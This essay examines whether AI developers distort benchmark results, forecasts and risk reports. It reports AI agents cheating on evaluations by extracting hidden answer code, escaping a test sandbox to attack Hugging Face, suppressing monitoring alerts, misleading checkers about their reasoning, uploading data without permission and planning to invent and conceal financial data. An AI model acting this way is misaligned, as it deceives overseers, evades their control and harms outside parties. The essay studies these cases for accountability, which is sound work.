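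Some of the numbers changed after publication, which made reporters suspicious. Forlini compared archived copies of the launch page and found that Astra's hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) had fallen from 4.2% to 2% within hours and then returned to 4.2%. The score of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on a set of hard mathematics problems dropped from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. Two Stanford researchers wondered whether OpenAI was rerunning tests under different conditions until the numbers improved. OpenAI replied that most scores vary by a few points with the exact version and settings, and that it had made corrections.

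A later version of the page supports the more innocent explanation. It restores the original figures for the hallucination rate and for Fable 5.1's mathematics score. It keeps other changes, including higher health scores for two Anthropic models and a rise from 57.7% to 57.9% in Astra's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test. A company trying to flatter its model would have kept the changes it reversed. The Stanford researchers had a better complaint, which was that the system card didn't give the number of questions in the hallucination test, so an outsider can't tell whether a change from 4.2% to 2% is noise.

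*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) covers a wider range of tests, using scores collected by the research group Epoch AI. It compares benchmarks that developers report with ones they don't, and finds no statistically significant evidence of strategic reporting. That result doesn't rule out a small bias, or a large one on a few prominent tests.

### Three answers from one evaluation

Outside testers also have to choose their methods. The non-profit METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for software tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it found more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated on the same harness. It defined cheating as any attempt to exploit a bug in the test or use a forbidden method. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

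| How METR scores a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | More than 270 hours | – |

All three rules have drawbacks. Counting an attempt as a failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts leaves no data on several of the longest tasks, which is why that estimate is so uncertain. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark results and the general trend in AI progress that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

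OpenAI publicised none of the three figures. Its system card for GPT-5.6 summarised METR's findings, reported the unusually high rate of cheating and repeated that the result wasn't robust. If OpenAI had wanted to exaggerate, it could have quoted 270 hours. But a long time horizon would also have raised the question of whether the model could automate AI research, a capability that OpenAI's safety policy treats as a critical danger. OpenAI's silence about the figures is therefore weak evidence of its motives, and METR's doubts were reason enough not to publicise them.

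METR's independence was also limited. OpenAI had shared sensitive information with METR for the evaluation, so METR needed OpenAI's approval before publishing the post. METR reported that this review didn't change its conclusions, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Publishing the best of many

A developer can also raise its score by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best result. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found developers doing this on Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard. Visitors enter a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, and a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them. Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models there shortly before it released Llama 4 in April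 2025.

Suppose a developer submits 27 identical copies of a model whose true rating is 1,200. Each copy receives a limited number of votes, so its measured rating varies by luck, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of *n* such ratings exceeds the true one on average by

E[max(*Z*₁, …, *Z*ₙ)] × σ

where each *Z* is a random draw from a standard bell curve and σ is the standard deviation of the luck. For 27 copies the first term is about 2.0, so the best copy averages 1,220. If the developer releases that copy and the leaderboard publishes its rating, the model looks 20 points better than an equally good rival that entered once. Nobody has reported a false number or invented a vote.

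Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model from Cohere, where several of them worked, on the LMArena leaderboard. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlapped. The gap was indeed no larger than chance would produce, but a developer can exploit chance by entering a model twice and using the higher score.

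LMArena's stronger argument was that testing many versions helps developers find their best model, which is good for everyone. The versions usually do differ in quality. Suppose the standard deviation is 20 points for their true ratings and, as before, 10 points for luck. The highest score among 27 versions would then average about 1,245. Roughly 36 of the extra 45 points would come from real quality and nine from luck. The developer would be releasing a better model, at least by the tastes of the site's visitors. But a small company that entered only one version would not have had the same chance to choose.

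The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' paper gives inconsistent figures for the simulated gain, about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread in their simulation arbitrarily, and estimated a gain of about 11 points from 50 versions with 3,000 votes. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) puts the gain from 27 versions at 32 to 56 points in a sample of 4,676 matches, depending on how the ratings are produced. Most of the dispute is about how noisy the ratings are. By the formula above, LMArena's estimate implies a σ of about 5 points, while the 2026 estimate implies 16 to 28.

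Meta did more than choose the luckiest version. Readers thought the leaderboard rating for Llama 4 was for a model they could download, but it was for a different one. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators complained that Meta should have made clearer that its entry was a model customised to please human voters. Meta denied inflating its scores, but its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results, according to Forlini.

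LMArena first responded to the paper by saying that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. The software developer and blogger Simon Willison was disappointed by this response and argued that it skipped over the paper's point, which is that a developer can still decide which version to release after seeing all the scores.

By September 2025, LMArena had changed its rules to mark a privately tested model's rating as preliminary until enough new votes had come in after the model's release (LMArena, 2025). The new votes remove the part of the rating that came from luck, leaving the part that reflects real performance. For models that appear on the site before their official release, the leaderboard, now called Arena, has since begun requiring developers to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. It removes the model if they turn out to differ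 (Arena, 2026).

Developers may still test as many private versions as the site has room for, and only they see the results. Singh and colleagues had asked for every score to be published. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) points out that no fixed correction can work without this, because outsiders don't know how many versions there were. They also don't know how similar the versions were, and similar versions give the developer fewer independent chances. Readers are in the same position as the buyers in Dye's model, who can't tell whether a silent manufacturer has a bad test result.

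Top benchmark scores would be somewhat inflated even if every company entered only one model, because a model takes the lead partly by being good and partly by being lucky. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) examined SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, on which the top score rose 13 times during 2025. Seven of those rises were smaller than the estimated inflation of the current leaders' scores. A developer that announces such a record may sincerely believe it has built the best model. Halving the inflation would take about four times as many test questions.

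### Companies that measure their own automation

Outsiders can't rerun the tests behind some of the most important capability claims, because companies run them internally. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. The 26% covers work done under human supervision, and Anthropic acknowledged using its own models to make the ratings.

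A rating model could easily overstate how much work Claude leads. If people led 90% of the work and the model wrongly classified a tenth of that work as led by Claude, the index would be nine points too high. But a constant error of that size can't explain the rise, because it would have put February's figure at around 9% too. The error would have had to grow, for instance because Claude had begun to leave fuller records of its own contribution. Anthropic could test for this by having people rate a random sample of tasks from both months without seeing the model's ratings. The result would still depend on what counts as leading.

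OpenAI announced in the same month that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It used the term for a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI said people still set its research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

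OpenAI's earlier tests had similar limits, which it described openly. For GPT-5.6, it used 41 real bugs from its own research that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to solve, and reported that the models fixed only some of them. Another exercise measured how well a model could speed up the training of a small language model, and OpenAI cautioned that success didn't demonstrate the ability to design and run training at full scale. These caveats make deliberate exaggeration less likely. But OpenAI set its own research intern target, defined what counted as reaching it and then reported that it had reached it, which put the company in a good position to make the target easier to meet.

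### Forecasts that have come due

Executives at AI companies make many predictions about their technology, and the target dates for some of them have passed. The table lists five well-known predictions. They are not a representative sample, because people remember bold predictions, especially those that failed.

| Forecast | Due | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman of OpenAI, March 2021: software will read legal documents and give medical advice within five years | March 2026 | Chatbots were doing both by 2023, though not always reliably | Too cautious |
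| OpenAI, before GPT-4 finished training: the model's success rate on programming problems | On completion | Close for most groups of problems, too high for the easiest group | Accurate |
| Elon Musk of xAI, March 2024: AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year | End of 2025 | It was not, on most definitions | Too optimistic |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, March 2025: AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Anthropic put the share of its own merged code at over 80% in May 2026 | Too optimistic |
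| OpenAI, October 2025: an automated research intern by September 2026 | September 2026 | OpenAI announced that it had one | Met, on OpenAI's own measure |

The two forecasts that clearly failed both predicted dramatic progress within about two years. Musk's was far off, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 still scored 0.4% on the ARC-AGI-3 games in 2026. Amodei's wording was ambiguous. He was closer if he meant code at companies like his own, but much further off if he meant all the code in the world. None of the executives gave a probability that could be scored with a scoring rule.

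Both failed forecasts also suited the forecasters, whose companies needed investors. But sincere people make the same mistake, as the business owners in Bloom and colleagues' survey did, and people who choose to run AI companies probably expect more from AI than most. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 is the best evidence that developers can predict well when they have good data and a precise question. OpenAI recorded the forecast before it knew the result, but published it only afterwards. A company that makes many private forecasts can publish only the ones that came true, just as it can publish only the best of 27 models.

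Developers have also underestimated growth, which a habit of exaggeration wouldn't produce. Amodei said that Anthropic had planned its computing capacity for tenfold annual growth, but that revenue and usage grew at an annual rate of about 80 times in early 2026. How much capacity a company buys is better evidence of its private estimate than its chief executive's public statements, because buying too little or too much is expensive.

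People with no model to sell have also been too cautious. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected AI to need more moves than people to solve the games. In the harness with OpenAI's context management, Astra needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels.

The record fits sincere optimism about short deadlines better than deliberate distortion, but five hand-picked forecasts aren't enough evidence to be sure. Developers could provide better evidence by giving an outsider their internal forecasts for each new model before training ends. The outsider could then compare those forecasts with the results and with what executives told investors at the time.

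## Are AI developers' risk estimates distorted before they reach boards, regulators and the public?

No public case shows an AI developer reporting a risk estimate that it didn't believe. But developers have disclosed some incidents late or only in part, and they face untested allegations of worse conduct. They have also made several disclosures that hurt their interests.

Most of the known cases involve OpenAI. California has investigated and sued the company, but OpenAI has also published more about its own incidents than most rivals have, so a developer that published little might look more honest than it is.

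| Strength of the evidence | Cases |
|---|---|
| Documented misstatement of a risk estimate | None made public |
| Late or partial disclosure | OpenAI's agents on a German wiki; an Australian Medicare portal; an unknown share of OpenAI's 80 or more losses of control |
| Allegation, sometimes under oath | Sam Altman's candour with OpenAI's board; breaches of SB 53; California's claim that OpenAI's safety assurances misled the public |
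| Disclosure against the company's interest | OpenAI's incident reports; its "Critical" rating for Astra; decisions to hold models back |

### What OpenAI's directors heard

OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. The board said that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work, but it gave no examples (OpenAI, 2023). Altman was back within a week. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023) reported that, while negotiating his return, he offered to apologise publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views, which would have been an admission about boardroom politics rather than risk.

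Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, said in a May 2024 podcast interview that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so directors couldn't tell how well those processes were working. If she is right, the board's estimate of the company's risks was based on false information. But her account doesn't establish whether Altman knew the information was wrong or was honestly mistaken.

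A committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024 but not the full report. According to the summary, the old board acted because it had lost trust in Altman, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances, and his conduct did not require his removal. Bret Taylor, the new chairman, cited the review in reply to Toner's interview. The two accounts conflict less than his reply implied, since directors who did not believe any product was unsafe could still lose trust in someone who misdescribed safety processes.

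Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and another of the directors who dismissed Altman, testified in October 2025, in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Much of the memo's evidence came from Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, so it isn't fully independent of her account. The suit was about OpenAI's turn towards profit rather than what its directors knew, and a court has since thrown out Musk's claims, according to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026).

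Sworn testimony is stronger evidence than an unexplained press statement, but this testimony is about Altman's candour in general. To show that a risk estimate was distorted, someone would have to compare a particular board briefing with what its author knew at the time.

### The alleged breaches of SB 53

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law with four releases in 2026. The first was GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI rated "High" for cyber risk in February. OpenAI's policy required extra safeguards for models with that rating, to stop them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

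OpenAI replied that its policy was ambiguously worded, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It judged that this model couldn't, but said it had no definitive test of that ability and relied on indirect ones. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI published its narrower reading of the policy in the same document as the model's test results. The timing makes it look as if OpenAI redefined the threshold to avoid triggering it, but the company may have read the policy that way all along. An internal document from before the tests could show which explanation is right.

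The other three accusations concern the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May to comply with the law. It covers cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI said it would give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each category, but Forlini reported that no tiers appeared in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said that it was confident it complied with SB 53 and that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

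The missing cyber tier can't have hidden much, because OpenAI had rated Astra "Critical" for cyber risk under the older framework. The missing assessment of loss of control matters more, because the Midas Project says the older framework has no such category. OpenAI may have made the assessment and kept it private. If so, the dispute is about whether it had promised to publish it. Either way, the omission doesn't show that OpenAI privately thought the risk was high.

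No authority seems to have ruled on any of these accusations. The state's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on other laws.

### Eighty losses of control

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that OpenAI recently admitted to the state that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. An agent is a model that can carry out a series of actions on its own. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reported that, according to the state, this was more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found.

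This resembles the comparison between Japanese companies' public forecasts and their confidential survey answers, because OpenAI gave two audiences different information about the same thing. But a list of published incidents is not presented as complete, and OpenAI may have used different definitions for the two audiences. The number of incidents depends heavily on the definition. Mother Jones cites an Axios report from September that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had bypassed monitors or guardrails. Most were not public, and none was known to have caused tangible harm.

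California also alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight. But in the weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the state says, the company "ignored or missed" signs that they had escaped. The assurances were distorted if managers understood the signs and ignored them, but they may have been honest mistakes if managers missed the signs.

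Drawing on press reports, state attorneys general (2026) alleged in a letter to OpenAI on 4 August that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests and that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from several evaluations running at once. According to NPR, OpenAI admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. Among the public cases, this is the closest to a documented misstatement, because some staff evidently thought less of the monitoring than the alleged assurances implied. It would be one if the people who gave the assurances knew what those researchers thought.

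OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit singled out the company over a problem that every major AI developer had identified. He told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the state. The state disputes the last point, saying OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. No court has tested either account.

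A developer can also sincerely report a low risk because it hasn't looked for problems. Hugging Face detected and stopped the July attack days before OpenAI connected the attack with its own tests, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. During those days, OpenAI's private estimate of the number of attacks under way was presumably zero, so reporting zero would have been an honest error, even if better monitoring would have prevented it. A company that monitors less saves money and avoids learning things it would have to report, so judging reports only by their sincerity gives companies a reason to monitor less.

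### How late is a late disclosure?

OpenAI learned in August 2026 that one of its agents had gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It told the Australian government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later. California's complaint against OpenAI seems to refer to the same incident when it mentions foreign government databases holding sensitive health information, though it doesn't name the country. OpenAI says it notified the organisations affected by its incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

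A company might need several weeks to work out what an agent had done. It might also wait in the hope that the problem would turn out to be small, or until a product launch had passed. We can't tell from the two dates which explanation is right. For comparison, California's 15-day deadline for critical safety incidents would have allowed a notice on 10 September only if OpenAI had discovered the incident on or after 26 August.

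That deadline didn't apply, and it wouldn't have applied to the Hugging Face attack either. According to the California State Assembly, lawmakers narrowed SB 53 before passing it. They limited some categories of reportable incident to those that caused actual harm, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. KQED adds that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running when its agents escaped. *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that OpenAI's request of 22 August would extend the law to training and evaluation.

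OpenAI disclosed another incident only after outsiders had found it. In early September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective documented about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on an abandoned German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. According to Gizmodo, the company also said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents.

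It began publishing incidents under new criteria on 16 September. They are much broader than California's law:

| | SB 53's duty to report incidents | OpenAI's own criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Must the incident have caused harm? | Generally yes | No |
| Do safety tests count? | Not the kind that led to the Hugging Face attack | Yes |
| Who receives the report? | The state's emergency services office | The public |
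| Who defines a reportable incident? | The legislature | OpenAI |

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists seven design choices, including whether near misses count, whether reporters can stay anonymous, how an authority enforces reporting, and what happens after a report arrives. OpenAI's criteria for near misses are broad. But the company both decides which incidents qualify and reports them, so an outsider can't tell how many it has left out.

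The first six reports described misbehaviour by OpenAI's models. Hürriyet Daily News describes one model that uploaded a file of research data to the internet without permission so that it could cite the file in its answer. Another left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user. OpenAI said the six cases didn't indicate how often such behaviour occurred. Publishing them was against the company's interest, but readers still didn't learn the rate, which would be more useful for estimating risk.

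Anthropic published a similar report in October. Its models had exploited software flaws, submitted real online forms and got around limits on their access to data and tools, according to Ta Nea's *OpenAI και Anthropic έφτιαξαν μοντέλα AI που τρέμουν να βγάλουν στην αγορά* (2026). Anthropic said the incidents had limited effects and didn't involve customer data or its internal systems.

### Admissions that cost something

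OpenAI gave Astra its highest rating for cyber risk, "Critical", which means that a model can carry out advanced cyberattacks on its own. The tests leave room for judgement, so a company that wanted to understate the danger could have argued for "High". OpenAI also restricted access to Astra's full cyber abilities. A company that wanted a frightening rating only to advertise a powerful product wouldn't need to turn away customers.

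OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal system used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. On 18 November it said it was holding back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, and now required stronger evidence of good behaviour during training. Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026) reports both decisions and Anthropic's statement that it had delayed early training of a recent model to strengthen safety. Both companies made these decisions under close public scrutiny and might have acted differently without it.

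Anthropic weakened a related promise in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need, had included a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Under version 3.0, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. KQED reported that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause. An Anthropic spokesperson later told Axios that the company can slow down or hold back a model even when doing so is costly.

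An open change of policy isn't distortion, because readers can see the new wording. It may even make risk reports more candid. If a finding of high risk no longer forces a pause, the people who write the report have less to lose by making that finding. But without the required pause, an honest report also gives the public less protection.

### Staff who expect worse

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful unreleased models. It cited more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others thought the companies should stop training new models. Several feared that executives no longer grasped how severe the risks were and would put profit first.

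The companies didn't directly contest the staff's assessment. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements might slow releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*.

This looks like the gap between engineers and managers at NASA, but we don't know what probability of disaster any of the sources would give, or what figure, if any, executives have given their boards. People who are worried may also be more willing to talk to a reporter, so we can't infer what most staff think from two dozen sources.

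Much of the pessimism was already public. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the American government to support international work on ways to regulate the pace of development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In September OpenAI said the industry hadn't solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer". The Axios report is better evidence that staff and executives disagreed than that the companies hid their worries from the public.

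### What outside testers found

Outsiders have checked some of the developers' accounts, with mixed results. OpenAI said in July that its agents had reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test they were taking. METR later examined the agents' behaviour and reasoning and concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers. OpenAI had little to gain from choosing one explanation over the other, so its first account was probably a hurried but honest mistake.

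METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, and OpenAI published their own reports on the same day. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirmed that the company's models had exploited flaws in shared infrastructure and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. The reviews added detail to OpenAI's account and corrected the motive, but they didn't uncover an attack that the company had denied.

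The UK government's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In a simulated network, the model completed an attack on targets outside its instructions in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web. The increase casts doubt on OpenAI's claim that Astra was the world's most "aligned" model, but doesn't refute it, because the institute counted completed attacks, and a more skilful model would complete more of them even if it were no more inclined to attack. The result is consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" rating.

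In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without asking the developers for permission. Its investigators opened ordinary accounts, posed as members of the public and tried to get help with an attack on either people or the electricity grid. All four systems refused some requests, but each gave usable information in less than 12 hours of testing, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. The GAO consulted experts and judged the resulting plans largely viable, although some contained mistakes.

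OpenAI's figures for the same test sound very different. The company reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and found that only three fell short of its current policy, according to Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*. Both judgements could be correct. If each response independently has a 1% chance of breaking the policy, someone who receives 325 responses has a

1 − 0.99³²⁵ ≈ 96%

chance of getting at least one that does. A user might also build a dangerous plan from answers that are each acceptable alone. A developer that reports the failure rate per response can therefore be accurate and still leave readers with far too low an estimate of the risk from a persistent user.

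The companies had reasonable objections to the tests. OpenAI said the GAO hadn't consistently separated ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators and outside research. Anthropic asked whether AI had given the investigators any advantage over ordinary internet searches, and the GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful. Without one, the tests can show that safeguards failed but not how much the failure added to the risk. The GAO also agreed that it had run too few trials for statistical significance, and that nobody should use them to rank the four systems.

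All four companies said they had since improved their safeguards. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan* reports that OpenAI replayed the requests on GPT-6 Astra and said the newer model generally refused more of them or gave safer answers. Nobody outside the company verified this. A replay is also an easier test than the original, because the GAO's investigators had adapted their questions to each system's answers. A fair retest would give new investigators the same 12 hours with the new model.

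### Who lets the reviewers in?

The GAO's investigators could work independently of the developers because they needed only a subscription, and FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* notes that the developers didn't know about the research. But this method works only for products on sale. Reviewers who want to examine an unreleased model, the messages its agents exchanged or the company's internal monitoring need the developer's cooperation, and they may lose access if the developer dislikes what they write.

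OpenAI says it commissioned one of the independent reports on the Hugging Face attack. *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that on 16 November, the day California sued, the company announced that four outside evaluators would monitor its systems during tests before release. As with Gujarat's auditors, the evaluators' independence will depend on who selects and pays them. It will also depend on whether they can publish without approval and whether OpenAI can dismiss them.

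Outside testers may also have much less time with a model than its developer does. Delaney and colleagues point out that METR had three weeks with GPT-5 before its release, whereas OpenAI had used GPT-4 internally for about six months before that model's launch. Some internal models may never be released, so they would miss the outside testing that comes with a product launch. Axios reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have discussed keeping their strongest models for their own use. If they do, the models that most need independent testing could get less of it than weaker models that are released.

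### Which checks would work?

Several methods that detect distortion elsewhere would also work on AI developers, if outsiders had the documents. California is well placed to compare what a company tells different audiences. It could check developers' summaries of the risks from internal use against system cards and, if it obtained them, board briefings from the same weeks. The law keeps the summaries confidential, so researchers and journalists can't do the same. Delaney and colleagues recommend a public report on the danger of models misbehaving, with a confidential annex on employees who might steal or misuse the models, because details of the defences against those employees could help a thief.

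Independent retesting works for claims about capabilities and safeguards. The tester needs the same version of the model that the developer tested, and should choose some tests the developer hasn't seen. The developer could also let the tester rerun a random sample of the developer's own tests, including those left out of the report.

Developers could give an auditor their risk estimates before each test, as they could with capability forecasts. Suppose safety staff predict a 5% chance that agents will escape in each of 40 test runs, or two escapes on average. If the estimate is right and the runs are independent, the chance of six or more escapes is only about 1.4%, so six would be strong evidence that the staff had underestimated the risk. To detect distortion, the auditor would need to compare the staff's 5% with the figure executives gave the board.

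An auditor could also require the company to keep every draft of a risk report and record who changed any conclusion and why. If an engineer wrote that a safeguard was weak and an executive changed "weak" to "adequate", the auditor could ask what new evidence prompted the change. Such a record would have simplified OpenAI's dispute over its safeguards policy. But staff who know that an auditor will read their drafts may voice their doubts only in conversation, so the auditor would also need to interview them privately.

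None of this tests the most important estimates against actual outcomes. No AI system has caused a catastrophe on the scale SB 53 describes, but a few years without one is weak evidence of safety, as it was for the chemical plant. There are also no earlier catastrophes of this kind from which to estimate a base rate.

Outsiders can still check parts of such an estimate without waiting for a catastrophe. In the earlier example, a company put the risk of serious sabotage at 1.8%, partly because it gave the model only a 20% chance of getting the opportunity. Suppose the model repeatedly escapes during tests, and an auditor concludes that this chance should be 60%. The overall estimate would then rise to 5.4%. The company should revise its report, and the auditor could ask why if it didn't.

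Motive is the hardest part to check. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Sources told Axios that some unreleased models gave misleading explanations of their reasoning to satisfy the people checking them. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, the company and the outside tester may both conclude that it is safe, but their agreement won't make the risk estimate more accurate.
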